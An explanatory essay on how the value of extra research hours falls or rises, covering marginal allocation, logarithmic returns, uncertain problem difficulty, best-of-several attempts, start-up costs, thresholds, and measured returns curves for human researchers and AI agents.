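# Returns to extra hours in research: when they fall, when they rise, and how to choose the next task

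## The marginal-hour rule and what it assumes

Returns to research effort are the value gained by putting more hours into a piece of research. The subject draws on economics and operations research, which study how to divide a limited budget among competing uses. A researcher in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, may have a half-finished experiment, a paper to revise and a new idea to try in the same week. Common advice is to ask where one more hour would do the most good, which gives the right answer under fairly strict conditions.

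### Curves, slopes and costs

A returns curve shows a project's total value as a function of the hours put into it. Its slope is the marginal value, or the value the next hour adds. The average value is total value divided by total hours. If the first hour on a project yields 10 and the second yields 6, the average after two hours is 8, but the third hour may yield only 3. People who value their time by dividing past output by past hours are using the average in a decision that depends on the marginal value.

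The opportunity cost of an hour is the value of its best alternative use. The online essay *How much do you think your time is worth?* gives the example of someone who spends an hour cleaning a friend's car to save her ten dollars. That person can check whether this was sensible by considering the second-best option for the hour.

Returns curves come in four basic shapes. A concave curve rises steeply and then flattens, so each further hour adds less than the one before (diminishing returns). Searching a model's answers for failures may follow this pattern, with the obvious failures turning up early. A convex curve starts almost flat and steepens, so each further hour adds more (increasing returns). An S-shaped curve is convex at first and concave later, as when a researcher has to learn a codebase before running any experiments. A step curve stays at or near zero up to a threshold, jumps,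 and is flat again. For example, a proof with a gap is often worth little until someone closes the gap.

### The rule and why it works

The marginal-hour rule is to spend each hour on the task where it adds the most value. Operations researchers call this the greedy or marginal allocation procedure. According to Federgruen and Groenevelt's *The Greedy Procedure for Resource Allocation Problems* (1986), Gross proved in 1956 that the procedure is optimal for concave returns under a single budget, and several later authors rediscovered the result.

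The table below gives the value of successive hours on three projects. Project C can wait for a moment.

| Project | 1st hour | 2nd hour | 3rd hour | 4th hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

In *On marginal allocation*, a lecture note from the Swedish university KTH, Svanberg applies the procedure to a table of this kind by repeatedly crossing out the largest remaining number until the budget is used up. With four hours to divide between A and B, the researcher takes 10 from A, 8 from B, 6 from A and 5 from B, for a total of 29. Three hours on one project and one on the other give 27, whichever project gets the three. All four hours on A give 20, and all four on B give 19.

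Any four-hour plan takes four numbers from the table, so its total can't exceed the sum of the four largest. The numbers in each row must be taken in order, because the second hour on A comes after the first. With diminishing returns, each row falls from left to right, so a researcher who takes the largest numbers first also takes each row in order.

The rule also puts a value on time. Every hour in the plan was worth at least 5, and every hour left out is worth at most 4. If hours can be divided as finely as one likes, the two figures become equal. In *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation*, which treats a learner dividing practice among skills, Rao (2026) states the condition for strictly concave curves: every activity that receives time has the same marginal value, and every activity that receives none would start at or below that value. This shared value is the opportunity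 cost of an hour.

The researcher also doesn't need to know how many hours she will have. The best three-hour plan for A and B is the best four-hour plan without its last hour, so if she has to stop after three hours, she has still followed the best three-hour plan. *Online Stochastic Allocation with Increasing Returns* (Sun and Lin, 2026) makes the same point about a seller who assigns arriving customers to products. When rewards per customer never rise, and any customer can go to any product, the greedy choice is optimal for every possible number of arrivals.

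Even with concave curves, the rule has limits. Svanberg's procedure divides each gain by the hours it takes, so it can handle blocks of unequal length, but the result is then guaranteed to be optimal only for budgets that match the total hours allocated after one of its steps. With equal blocks, it is optimal for any budget. The rule also assumes that hours are the only scarce input. Federgruen and Groenevelt show that the greedy procedure can fail even for strictly concave returns when the constraints are more complicated, as they can be if projects also draw on a shared computing allowance at different rates.

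### What happens with project C

The researcher can now choose among all three projects. Her first hour on C would yield 0, against 10 on A, so she starts A. C's first hour loses each later comparison too, and after four hours she has 29. Four hours on C would have given her 40. With eight hours the gap widens. If she follows the rule, she completes A and B for a total of 39, while four hours on C plus the best four hours of A and B would give her 69.

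The rule compares only one step at a time. Suppose she starts with two hours each on A and B and moves them to C one at a time, giving up the least valuable hour each time. Her total goes from 29 to 24, then 18, then 10, and then 40. The first three moves each make her worse off, so if she accepts only immediate improvements, she keeps her starting allocation, which mathematicians call a local peak. When the curves are concave and there is a single budget, every local peak is also the highest point, so one-step comparisons are enough. In other cases the loss can be arbitrarily large. If C's payoff were 4,000 instead of 40, following the rule would still leave her with 29. Sun and Lin prove the equivalent for their model, in which the greedy policy can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible reward.

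The total number of hours available starts to matter too. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), describe a newspaper company with a few hours of computing time each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, the best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, for savings of 2.5. With a sixth hour, the best plan is instead to spend all six on the third city, for savings of 4.

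Not knowing the budget therefore lowers the return a researcher can expect. In an example from Sun and Lin, restated in terms of hours and projects, a second hour will become available with probability *p*. One project yields 1 for its only hour. The other yields nothing for its first hour and 1/*p* for its second. Starting either yields exactly 1 in expectation. Someone who knew beforehand whether the second hour would come would average 2 − *p*, which is close to 2 when *p* is small, but no policy without that knowledge can average more than 1. With *m* projects that yield returns at different thresholds, the share of the informed average that a policy can guarantee falls to 1/*m*.

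When the budget and the curves are known, the best replacement for the rule depends on the curves' shapes. If the curves are all convex and have the same shape, Rao shows that the whole budget should go to one activity. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) considers a person with a fixed time for a set of identical tasks and finds that the best plan divides the time equally among some of them and gives none to the rest. All the tasks are sure to get a share only if the curve is concave. For arbitrary mixtures of curves, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large instance. Their proof uses curves that stay flat during a set-up phase and then rise. However, *Efficient Resource Allocation with Non-Concave Objective Functions* (Andersson and Ygge, 2001) gives an efficient method for curves that are not concave but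 still fairly well shaped.

For one researcher, the hard part is filling in the table, and the computational difficulty is close to irrelevant. Sun and Lin give a standard method that takes on the order of *m*(*B* + 1)² steps for *m* options that can absorb *B* units in total. For ten projects that can absorb 40 hours between them, that is roughly 17,000 steps, which a laptop finishes at once.

### Five assumptions

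The marginal-hour rule needs all of the following.

1. Returns diminish on every project. Otherwise the researcher can pass over a project, like C, whose gains come late.
2. She knows the curves. Otherwise she ranks projects by guesswork and may never work on the better one for long enough to find out that it is better.
3. The projects do not affect one another. Otherwise the separate values do not add up to the true total, because a result on A can make B more valuable or redundant.
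4. The value of an hour does not depend on the date. Otherwise she may spend today on work that could have waited and miss work that could not.
5. Other people's effort stays fixed. Otherwise several people can choose the same best hour and do the same work twice.

Computer scientists study how to choose among options with unknown return curves as the "improving multi-armed bandits" problem, named after slot machines with several arms. Each arm stands for an option, and pulling it yields a reward that grows with the number of earlier pulls of that arm. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) lists choosing a research area as one situation that fits this model. In the worst case, described in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024), one arm yields nothing for the first half of the available pulls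 and 1 per pull after that, while the other arms never yield anything, so nobody can identify the good arm until it is too late to profit from it.

Papers on this problem therefore usually assume that the reward per pull rises by ever smaller amounts. They call this diminishing returns, but the total still curves upwards, so it counts as increasing returns in the sense defined above. Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* that with *k* arms, any deterministic method can fall short of the best arm by a factor proportional to *k*, and any randomised method by a factor proportional to the square root of *k*. Ignoring constant factors, a researcher choosing among nine areas could get only a ninth of what the best area would have yielded with a deterministic method, or a third with a randomised one.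 These are worst cases, with curves chosen to make the method perform badly. Blum and colleagues obtain better guarantees when the curves are better behaved, and a researcher who has seen similar projects starts with more information than the model allows.

Adding up the returns from different projects assumes that the projects are separate, which is easy to overlook. Rao opens with a saying attributed to Bruce Lee, that a man who has practised one kick ten thousand times is more to be feared than a man who has practised ten thousand kicks once. If skills have identical concave learning curves and effectiveness is the sum of the skills, equal practice is best and the saying is wrong. With the same curves, the saying is right if only the strongest kick counts. Rao connects the two cases with a parameter *p*, where *p* = 1 gives the plain sum and only the best skill matters when *p* is very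 large. When skill grows as practice to the power α, with α between 0 and 1, the best plan switches from equal practice to a single skill at *p* = 1/α, which is *p* = 2 for a square-root curve.

The same thing happens in the table if A and B are two attempts at one problem and only the better result counts. Two hours on each are then worth 16, while four hours on A are worth 20. Following the marginal-hour rule leads to the worse plan, two hours on each, because the rule adds the two results together.

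The value of an hour depends on when it is worked, in more than one way. *Your Time Might Be More Valuable Than You Think* argues that a person should value an hour saved now as much as the marginal hour at the end of their career, since much of the benefit of early work is the skill it builds. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports, with some suspicion, the claim that most of the relevant AI safety work will happen at "crunch time", the last stretch before very capable systems arrive. If that were true, an hour this year and an hour in that period would need separate tables.

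Suppose two researchers each have two hours to split between A and B and do not talk to each other. Both do the first hour of A and the first hour of B. If duplicated work adds nothing, their four hours yield 18 instead of 29.

### Three different margins

"Is one more hour worth it?" can mean three things, and an answer to one is often passed off as an answer to another.

An extra hour may mean one more hour on this project within a fixed working week, in which case it has to come from another project. Leaving C aside, suppose the researcher spends two hours each on A and B. A third hour on A would add 3, but she would give up the second hour on B, which is worth 5, for a net loss of 2.

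The hour may instead be added to her working week. She would spend a fifth hour on B, where it adds 4. She would give up rest, sleep or time with other people, and being tired may also lower the value of the hours she already works. The table doesn't include either loss, so she can't use it to decide whether to work longer.

Or the question may be about one more person-hour in a whole field, where the curve adds up everybody's work. This is the curve people mean when they say that a field has logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of total effort adds the same value. It can have a different shape from the curves of the individual projects. Suppose a field consists of many four-hour projects that produce value only on completion, the best worth 40, the next 30, the next 20, and so on. If people take up the best ones first, the field shows diminishing returns over hundreds of hours, although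 no single project does. A researcher three hours into the project worth 20 still gains 20 from her next hour, however crowded the field has become.

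## Why extra hours on a project usually yield less

The marginal-hour rule works only if returns diminish on every project, and in research they often do. People tend to take the easiest gains first. They also rarely know how hard a problem is, and each later hour is less likely to be the one that solves it. When they repeat an attempt, the new result counts only if it beats the best one so far. In these last two cases, later hours can add less on average even if the work is just as good.

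### Taking the easiest gains first

Suppose a researcher wants to run three checks on a model, each worth 6 units, which take one, two and six hours. If she starts with the shortest, she gains 6 units per hour, then 3, then 1. If she starts with the longest, she gains the same 18 units over nine hours, but her returns rise. The diminishing returns therefore come from the order, and they depend on her being able to collect each gain separately and having some idea of how long each check will take.

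If the value of each successive option falls steeply enough, their total value is limited, however many there are. The online essay *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers lines of inquiry whose promise ranges over many orders of magnitude. If the first is worth 1 and each later one half as much as the one before, even an endless list is worth no more than 2. The essay concedes that this model largely assumes its conclusion.

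Figures from real AI research are scarce. One source is *Expenditure horizon* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It covers the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Until about the 19th record, each 1% cut in training time took less than an hour and a half of labour, or roughly $200 at $150 an hour. After that, each 1% cut took about 16 hours, or about $2,500.

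Part of that jump comes from how the hours were counted. The early contributors mostly imported or adapted other people's techniques, and METR could not count the hours spent developing them. It estimates that an original change takes about eight times as much work per 1% gain as a copied one. Still, contributors did most of their borrowing before most of their inventing, which is one way of taking the easy gains first.

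From then on, the hours of work needed to cut training time by another 1% hardly changed, even as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Two prolific contributors told METR that ideas were getting harder to find, but that their own tools and intuitions were improving. The estimates of hours are very uncertain because they come from those interviews and from a language model, which estimated about 7 hours for a record whose author reported 40. METR doubts that the hours needed would stay constant over a wider range.

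Whether these later figures show diminishing returns depends on how value is measured. Cutting run time by 1% saves 1.8 seconds on a three-minute run and 0.9 seconds on a 90-second run, so the value of 16 hours' work halved for someone with a fixed number of runs to do. It doubled for someone with a fixed amount of computing time, because an hour holds 20 runs of three minutes or 40 runs of 90 seconds, and 1% more runs means an extra 0.2 runs in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

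*The law of logarithmic returns* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) claims that returns to work on a whole field are roughly logarithmic, at least over a reasonable range, if the field has many dissimilar problems.

In a companion essay on the theory, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties of the problems range smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easy ones. One of his numerical examples has 100 problems of equal value. The first takes 1 unit of work, and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before. If people solve them in order, 500 units of work are enough for 66 problems, 1,000 for 80 and 2,000 for 94. Each doubling adds 14 problems because the next problem takes about a twentieth of all the work so far.

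People solve the easiest problems first even if they don't know which ones are easy and divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. In the example, 1,000 units of work divided this way solve 58 problems. The marginal value is then about a quarter of what it was at 200 units, whereas exactly logarithmic returns would make it a fifth. The logarithmic fit gets worse towards the end of the list, when the same effort goes into fewer and fewer problems. Cotton-Barratt doubts this matters much in practice, since most fields take on more questions as they grow.

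Nicholas Rescher had reached the same law in *Scientific Progress* (1978). As Cotton-Barratt recounts, Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries accumulate linearly over time while resources grow exponentially, and he inferred that returns to resources must be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt started from the theory instead and predicted the linear output. If resources grow by a constant percentage each year, their logarithm grows by a constant amount each year, and with logarithmic returns so does output. He illustrates this with medical research. If spending rises by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase adds 0.6 months. By the same arithmetic, a doubling adds about 14 months.

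Linear output from exponential inputs is only weak evidence for the law, because other things can slow a field down. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while resources have grown exponentially, but Cotton-Barratt accepts that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only reason. Counting discoveries also treats them all as equally valuable.

He expects the law to fail in very young fields, where returns may be higher than logarithmic, and in nearly finished ones, where they may be lower. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to join a field. If total effort grows fourfold, marginal value falls to a quarter with logarithmic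 returns, but only to a half with square-root returns. The law also fails if one discovery is worth far more than any other, since the field's returns then jump when somebody makes it.

### Not knowing how hard the problem is

Some problems yield nothing until they are completely solved. In his essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt describes such a problem by a single number, its difficulty *D*, which is the hours of work needed to solve it. The true returns curve is therefore a step at *D* hours. A researcher who doesn't know *D* has to plan using the probability that her hours will be enough.

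Suppose she thinks that the problem needs between 100 and 10,000 hours, and that every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the answer. Her beliefs are then uniform on a logarithmic scale. The range has a length of ln(10,000) − ln(100) = ln(100) on that scale, or about 4.6, and *h* hours of work cover ln(*h*) − ln(100) = ln(*h*/100) of it. The chance of success within *h* hours is the share she has covered:

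*P*(*h*) = ln(*h*/100) / ln(100)

At 1,000 hours this is ln(10)/ln(100), or one half, so the 900 hours from 100 to 1,000 are worth as much as the 9,000 hours from 1,000 to 10,000. Each doubling within the range adds 15 percentage points.

The chance that the next hour brings success is the slope of this curve, 1/(*h* × ln(100)). The expected value of that hour is this chance multiplied by the value of a solution. The table uses a value of 10,000 for a solution and shows the value of each hour as estimated before the work starts.

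| Hours of work | Chance of success by then | Chance that the next hour succeeds | Value of the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 0.109% | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.022% | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 85% | 0.004% | 0.43 |

An hour of work after the first 5,000 is worth a twenty-fifth as much as an hour after the first 200, although the researcher works just as well in both. It adds only 0.02% to the total, compared with 0.5% at 200 hours, so it covers a much shorter stretch of the logarithmic scale. The table's figure is too low for someone who has already worked 1,000 hours without success, because she has ruled out the easier cases.

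The expected curve is concave only from 100 hours onwards, because the first 100 hours are assumed to achieve nothing. The project is therefore not worth starting for anyone who plans to stop at 100 hours.

Cotton-Barratt offers the uniform spread as a rough approximation for people who don't know even the order of magnitude of the difficulty. Their beliefs should form a fairly smooth curve on a logarithmic scale, without a sharp peak, so a flat line approximates it tolerably over the middle of the range. In his illustration, the flat line is rarely wrong there by much more than a factor of two. To test for this kind of ignorance, he suggests checking that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. The researcher above fails the test because she gives 50% to the range from 100 to 1,000 hours. To pass with a uniform spread, she would need a range as wide as 10 to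 22,000 hours.

He also describes two cases where a person is very unsure of the difficulty but knows too much for the approximation to work. In the first, a project combines a part of unknown difficulty with 1,000 hours of routine work, so the total must be at least 1,000 hours, and many of the likely totals may be just above that. In the second, a slow but certain method takes 100,000 hours, and the only question is whether a quicker one exists. The chance of success then rises roughly logarithmically for a long time and jumps at 100,000 hours.

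### Neglectedness

People who compare problems for donors or job-seekers often prefer neglected ones, which have received little work. GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, which advise on donations and careers, have used an informal model based on scale, neglectedness and tractability. Cotton-Barratt found that his own model produced the same three factors, though he had not aimed for them.

The derivation takes one step. With logarithmic returns, the chance of a solution is *k* × ln(*z*) plus a constant, where *z* is the total effort so far and *k* measures how far a given percentage increase in effort raises the chance. The slope is *k*/*z*. If a solution brings a benefit *B*, the value of one more hour is

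*kB*/*z*

Here *B* is the scale of the problem, *k* its tractability and 1/*z* its neglectedness. If two problems have the same scale and tractability, but people have put 10 years of work into one and 1,000 into the other, an hour on the first is worth 100 times as much as an hour on the second.

Tractability usually varies much less. In the uniform model, *k* equals *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the effort so far and *p* is the chance that a total effort of *y* would be enough. The logarithm is 2.3 if *y* is ten times *z* and 13.8 if *y* is a million times *z*, so for the same *p*, the value of an hour differs by a factor of only six. The exceptions are problems that are probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and problems that nobody could solve soon, like sending people to other stars.

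When other people are also working on the problem, Cotton-Barratt replaces the total effort so far with the annual effort, since the two are proportional in a field that grows at a steady rate. For nuclear fusion, he roughly guesses $5 billion in annual spending, $1,000 billion in annual benefits and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. Another dollar is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln(100)), or about $22.

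This reasoning applies only when we don't know how hard the problem is. Suppose a team knows that labeling 10,000 transcripts by hand will take 1,000 hours, and the labels are useless until all of them are finished. The 900th hour advances the job as much as the first, so 1/*z* is the wrong measure of an hour's value. One extra hour is worth nothing if the rest of the team is certain to stop after 600 hours, but it is worth as much as the whole project if they are certain to stop after 999, because it finishes the job.

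Cotton-Barratt would accept much of this, since he presents the logarithmic model as a starting point for people who lack better information. But he also argues that extra work on a problem usually brings the solution forward, because somebody would have solved it eventually. If the rest of the team works 500 hours a year until the job is finished, an extra hour brings the finish forward by 1/500 of a year, or about 17 hours of calendar time, whether 100 hours remain or 900. So even when the difficulty is known, the value of an extra hour is smooth, and it depends on how fast other people are working, not on how much they have already done. The argument depends on other people not changing their plans in response, and it fails if the labels are useful only before a fixed date.

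### Repeating an attempt and keeping the best

Researchers often make several attempts at something, such as a training run or a draft plan, and keep the best one. Suppose the attempts are independent and their quality is normally distributed. The table shows the expected quality of the best attempt, in standard deviations above the average.

| Number of attempts | Expected best | Gain per attempt since the previous row |
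|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.02 |

The second attempt adds 0.56, more than attempts 17 to 32 combined, which add 0.30. Each doubling of the number of attempts adds less than the one before, so the total gain here grows more slowly than logarithmically.

*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* gives a short proof that for a large class of distributions the expected best grows at most logarithmically. Let *X* be the quality of one attempt, *M* the best of *k* attempts and *t* any positive number. Because the exponential function is convex, exp(*t* × E[*M*]) is at most E[exp(*tM*)]. The term exp(*tM*) is the largest of *k* positive terms, one for each attempt, so it is at most their sum, and the expected sum is *k* × E[exp(*tX*)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

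E[*M*] ≤ (ln *k* + ln E[exp(*tX*)]) / *t*

The limit depends on the number of attempts, *k*, only through ln *k*. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the second logarithm is *t*²/2, and the value of *t* that makes the limit lowest gives √(2 ln *k*). With 32 attempts the limit is 2.63, somewhat above the true value of 2.07.

This assumes that the researcher can always tell which attempt is best. When she can't, extra attempts may eventually stop helping. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), quoted in METR's 2026 review of ways to measure AI capability, examined what happens when a language model answers the same question many times. As the number of answers grew ten-thousandfold, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising, often roughly logarithmically. But without an automatic way to check answers, common methods of picking one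 stopped improving after several hundred answers.

The essay mentions two ways to exceed the logarithmic limit. The first is to draw attempts from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a rare attempt is far better than the rest. The proof does not cover such distributions, but the researcher has to be able to recognise the rare attempt. The second is to improve an existing attempt instead of starting again. Returns are then linear if every round of improvement adds the same amount, but logarithmic again if each round's gain is inversely proportional to the number of rounds so far.

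The essay's main interest is in choosing experiments. It argues that a year spent thinking about a plan without new data will run into steeply diminishing returns, and that gathering data is usually likely to achieve more. One reason is that a good experiment changes the distribution from which later attempts come. In the table, going from 16 attempts to 32 adds 0.30 standard deviations. An experiment that improved every later attempt by 0.30 standard deviations would bring the same gain without the extra 16 attempts.

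The experiment has to be informative, though. *You can't skip exploration*, another online essay, argues that arbitrary data help little and that it is worth deliberately looking for observations that tell the researcher something new. Suppose that one of 1,024 changes to a codebase broke an experiment. Checking the changes one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. Testing the version halfway through the remaining changes halves the number of candidates each time, so ten tests are enough.

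Few research questions divide neatly. More often, a researcher searches through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. If she can examine 4,096 plans and each step offers four options, she can look six steps ahead. If she can rule out two of the four options at each step, she can look twelve steps ahead, but the thirteenth would still double her work. If each further step is worth the same, her returns are higher than before but still logarithmic in the work she does. The essay leaves open whether well-chosen experiments can do better than that in general.

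### Measured curves for people and AI agents

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin et al., 2025) compared returns to time for people and for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

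The experts' attempts lasted eight hours each. The 32-hour result combines separate attempts, and the gain beyond eight hours comes from keeping the best one. It is therefore poor evidence about what a single researcher would achieve by working past eight hours.

The agents in that study ran on models from 2024, so the ratios are out of date. In 2026 METR tested six newer agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. Each started from the 78th record and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including computing time for its experiments. METR calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each agent, which is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

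The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR rechecked the results of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and found no real improvement. Of the newer models, GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged roughly 70% of their ideas good enough to adopt, but described the changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs". The newer agents' returns were roughly logarithmic up to several thousand dollars, so the 2024 pattern of a strong start and a weaker finish still held on this task.

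These figures depend heavily on METR's estimate that people need $2,500 of labour per 1%. If the true cost were $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if it were $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR also counted computing time in the agents' costs, where it made up 70 to 90% of the total for most runs, but left it out for people because the contributors reported spending little on it. METR expects that cheaper runs would not change the horizons dramatically, because extra spending was no longer improving the agents' results much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 as newer models that METR did not include.

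Ten agents that each beat a person on a budget of $1,000 may not beat a person on $10,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, a second robot of the same kind finds little left to pick. A forum version of the work, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, puts the limit in March 2026 at about a month of professional effort on an optimisation problem, based on "a very loose reading of the evidence".

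Steeply diminishing returns also widen the gap between average and marginal value. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) considers a firm that spends money on agents until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. If spending 1% more at that point would raise the agents' total value by 0.25%, that value is four times what the firm spends, so each dollar has brought in four dollars on average even though the next would bring in less than one.

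A well-known chart in METR's report on GPT-5 makes human returns look better than they are. It plots spending against the length of task that a person or an agent can complete. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the human line rises almost straight while every agent's line flattens. But METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so paying someone to do an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as paying them to do a one-hour task. The human line is straight because of how METR measures length, so it isn't evidence that people escape diminishing returns.

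Better curves would help, but *FML-bench* (2026) notes that most benchmarks of machine-learning research report only final scores. An exception is AutoResearchExam, in which Bespoke Labs followed agents on 29 research tasks for 24 hours. The models ranked differently depending on the time budget, so results at one budget are a poor guide to results at another.

Curves for people are also hard to interpret because, as METR notes, someone who expects to work for a day will choose a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a week. A researcher with a week may spend the first day reading and setting up tools, and have no results yet. With only one day, she would have picked something she could finish. Her progress after the first day of a long project can therefore understate what she could achieve in a one-day project.

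## Why extra hours on a project can yield more

Later hours on a project can add more than early ones. One reason is start-up work. A researcher who spends her first day reading and setting up tools may have no results that evening, but that work makes her second day more productive. Thresholds can have the same effect, because a proof or a tool may be useless until it is finished. Later hours can also add more when the qualities of a project's parts multiply, as with the experiment and the writing in a paper, because improving one part makes improvements to the other worth more.

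### Start-up costs

A researcher joining an existing project may have to learn its code, read the papers behind it and find out what her colleagues have tried before she can add anything. Suppose this takes 10 hours and yields nothing, and every hour after that yields 3 units of output. After *h* hours, where *h* is at least 10, the total is 3(*h* − 10).

The marginal value rises only once, from 0 to 3, when the start-up work ends. After that, the returns curve is a straight line, with each hour adding 3. The average value per hour keeps rising, from 1.5 after 20 hours to 2.25 after 40 and 2.7 after 100, so someone who watches the average may wrongly think that the project is speeding up.

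Each extra hour on a project yields more than the last while the curve of total value against hours is convex. This happens if a researcher also learns from each experiment how to run the next one faster. If she then predicts the value of another hour from her last few, her estimate will be too low. The same method works well when a project only has a fixed set-up time and she has finished it.

Start-up work can also make a project worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. If other work yields 2 per hour, the project is worth starting only if *h* hours on it yield more than 2*h*, which takes more than 30 hours. Someone with 25 hours to spare should therefore not start it. But once she has done the 10 hours of start-up work, she can't get them back, so she only has to compare the project's 3 per hour with the 2 per hour from other work. She should then continue even if she has only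 five hours left.

Several projects can share the same start-up work. If three projects use the same code, she needs a little over 30 hours for all three combined. Other start-up work has to be repeated every session. If she needs half an hour to get back into a project, a four-hour session leaves 3.5 hours for useful work, while four one-hour sessions leave only two hours in total.

### Thresholds

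Projects such as proving a theorem or building a tool yield most of their value at the end, almost all at once. An unfinished proof may still contain a useful lemma, and a researcher may learn something from building a tool that crashes on every real model.

Whether the *expected* value of an hour rises or falls then depends on how well the researcher knows where the threshold is. The problem in the previous section might have taken anywhere from 100 to 10,000 hours, and expected returns diminished throughout that range. Suppose instead that she has written several similar proofs, and her estimate of the time this one will take is normally distributed with a mean of 50 hours and a standard deviation of 10 hours. The finished proof is worth 100.

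Her chance of finishing is 2% within 30 hours, 16% within 40, 50% within 50, 84% within 60 and 98% within 70. The first 30 hours add about 2 in expected value, the next ten add 14, and the ten after that add 34. After 50 hours the gains shrink again. Because she is unsure how long the project will take, its expected value rises in an S-shaped curve rather than a single step. The curve would be flatter if she were less sure of the 50-hour estimate. Thresholds therefore tend to produce rising expected returns on familiar kinds of work, and falling ones on open problems where nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the hours needed.

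Such a project is usually easier to judge as a whole attempt than hour by hour. The researcher can estimate the value of a realistic good outcome, the hours she would need for a decent chance of reaching it, and the size of that chance. She then multiplies the value by the chance and divides by the hours. By this measure, a 40-hour attempt at the proof is worth 0.4 per hour, and a 65-hour attempt is worth 1.44. If other work is worth 1 per hour, she should plan for 65 hours or not start.

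The measure slightly undervalues the project, because it counts all 65 hours even if she finishes after 45 and does something else with the rest. It also assumes that she has enough hours for at least one full attempt and that her projects don't affect one another.

### Parts whose qualities multiply

A paper is of little use if its experiment is broken or readers can't follow the write-up. In a simple model, the experiment and the write-up each get a score from 0 to 1, and the paper's value is the product of the two scores. Raising both scores by 0.1 adds 0.11 to the paper's value when they start at 0.5 (from 0.25 to 0.36) and 0.19 when they start at 0.9 (from 0.81 to 1).

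When a paper's value is the product of its parts' scores, returns to quality rise, but quality may get harder to improve. If a paper has two parts and each score grows in proportion to the hours spent on that part, doubling the hours on both makes the paper four times as valuable. If each score grows with the square root of the hours, the same doubling only doubles the value, so returns to hours are constant. If the scores grow more slowly than that, returns diminish even though the scores are multiplied. With three parts and square-root growth, doubling the hours multiplies the value by about 2.8, so returns rise. In general, when each score grows as a power of the hours spent on that part, returns to the whole project rise if the powers add up to more than 1.

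Multiplication also affects where to spend the next hour, because the same improvement adds more to the product when it is made to the weaker part. If the experiment scores 0.9 and the writing 0.3, improving the writing by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the product, while improving the experiment by 0.1 adds 0.03. A researcher who keeps polishing the experiment may mistake diminishing returns on the experiment for diminishing returns on the whole paper.

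### An S-shaped curve in numbers

Many projects combine a slow start with a limit on what they can achieve. A convenient curve of this shape is

*f*(*h*) = 100*h*² / (*h*² + 900)

The project can never be worth more than 100, and it is worth 50 after 30 hours. Its marginal value after *h* hours is 180,000*h* / (*h*² + 900)². The last column of the table shows the project's value minus the value of spending the same hours on other work worth 1 per hour.

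| Hours | Total value | Marginal value | Average value | Gain over other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.05 | 0.54 | −2.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 17 | 24.3 | 2.16 | 1.43 | 7.3 |
| 30 | 50.0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 20.0 |
| 44 | 68.3 | 0.98 | 1.55 | 24.3 |
| 60 | 80.0 | 0.53 | 1.33 | 20.0 |
| 90 | 90.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |

The marginal value peaks at about 17 hours. The average value keeps rising until 30 hours, because each hour up to then adds more than the average so far. At 30 hours both equal 1.67, and each hour after that lowers the average.

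The best place to stop is later than either peak. The researcher should continue as long as the next hour is worth more than her opportunity cost of 1, which is until about 44 hours. If she quits after 17 hours because her returns have started to fall, she gets less than a third of the gain she could have had.

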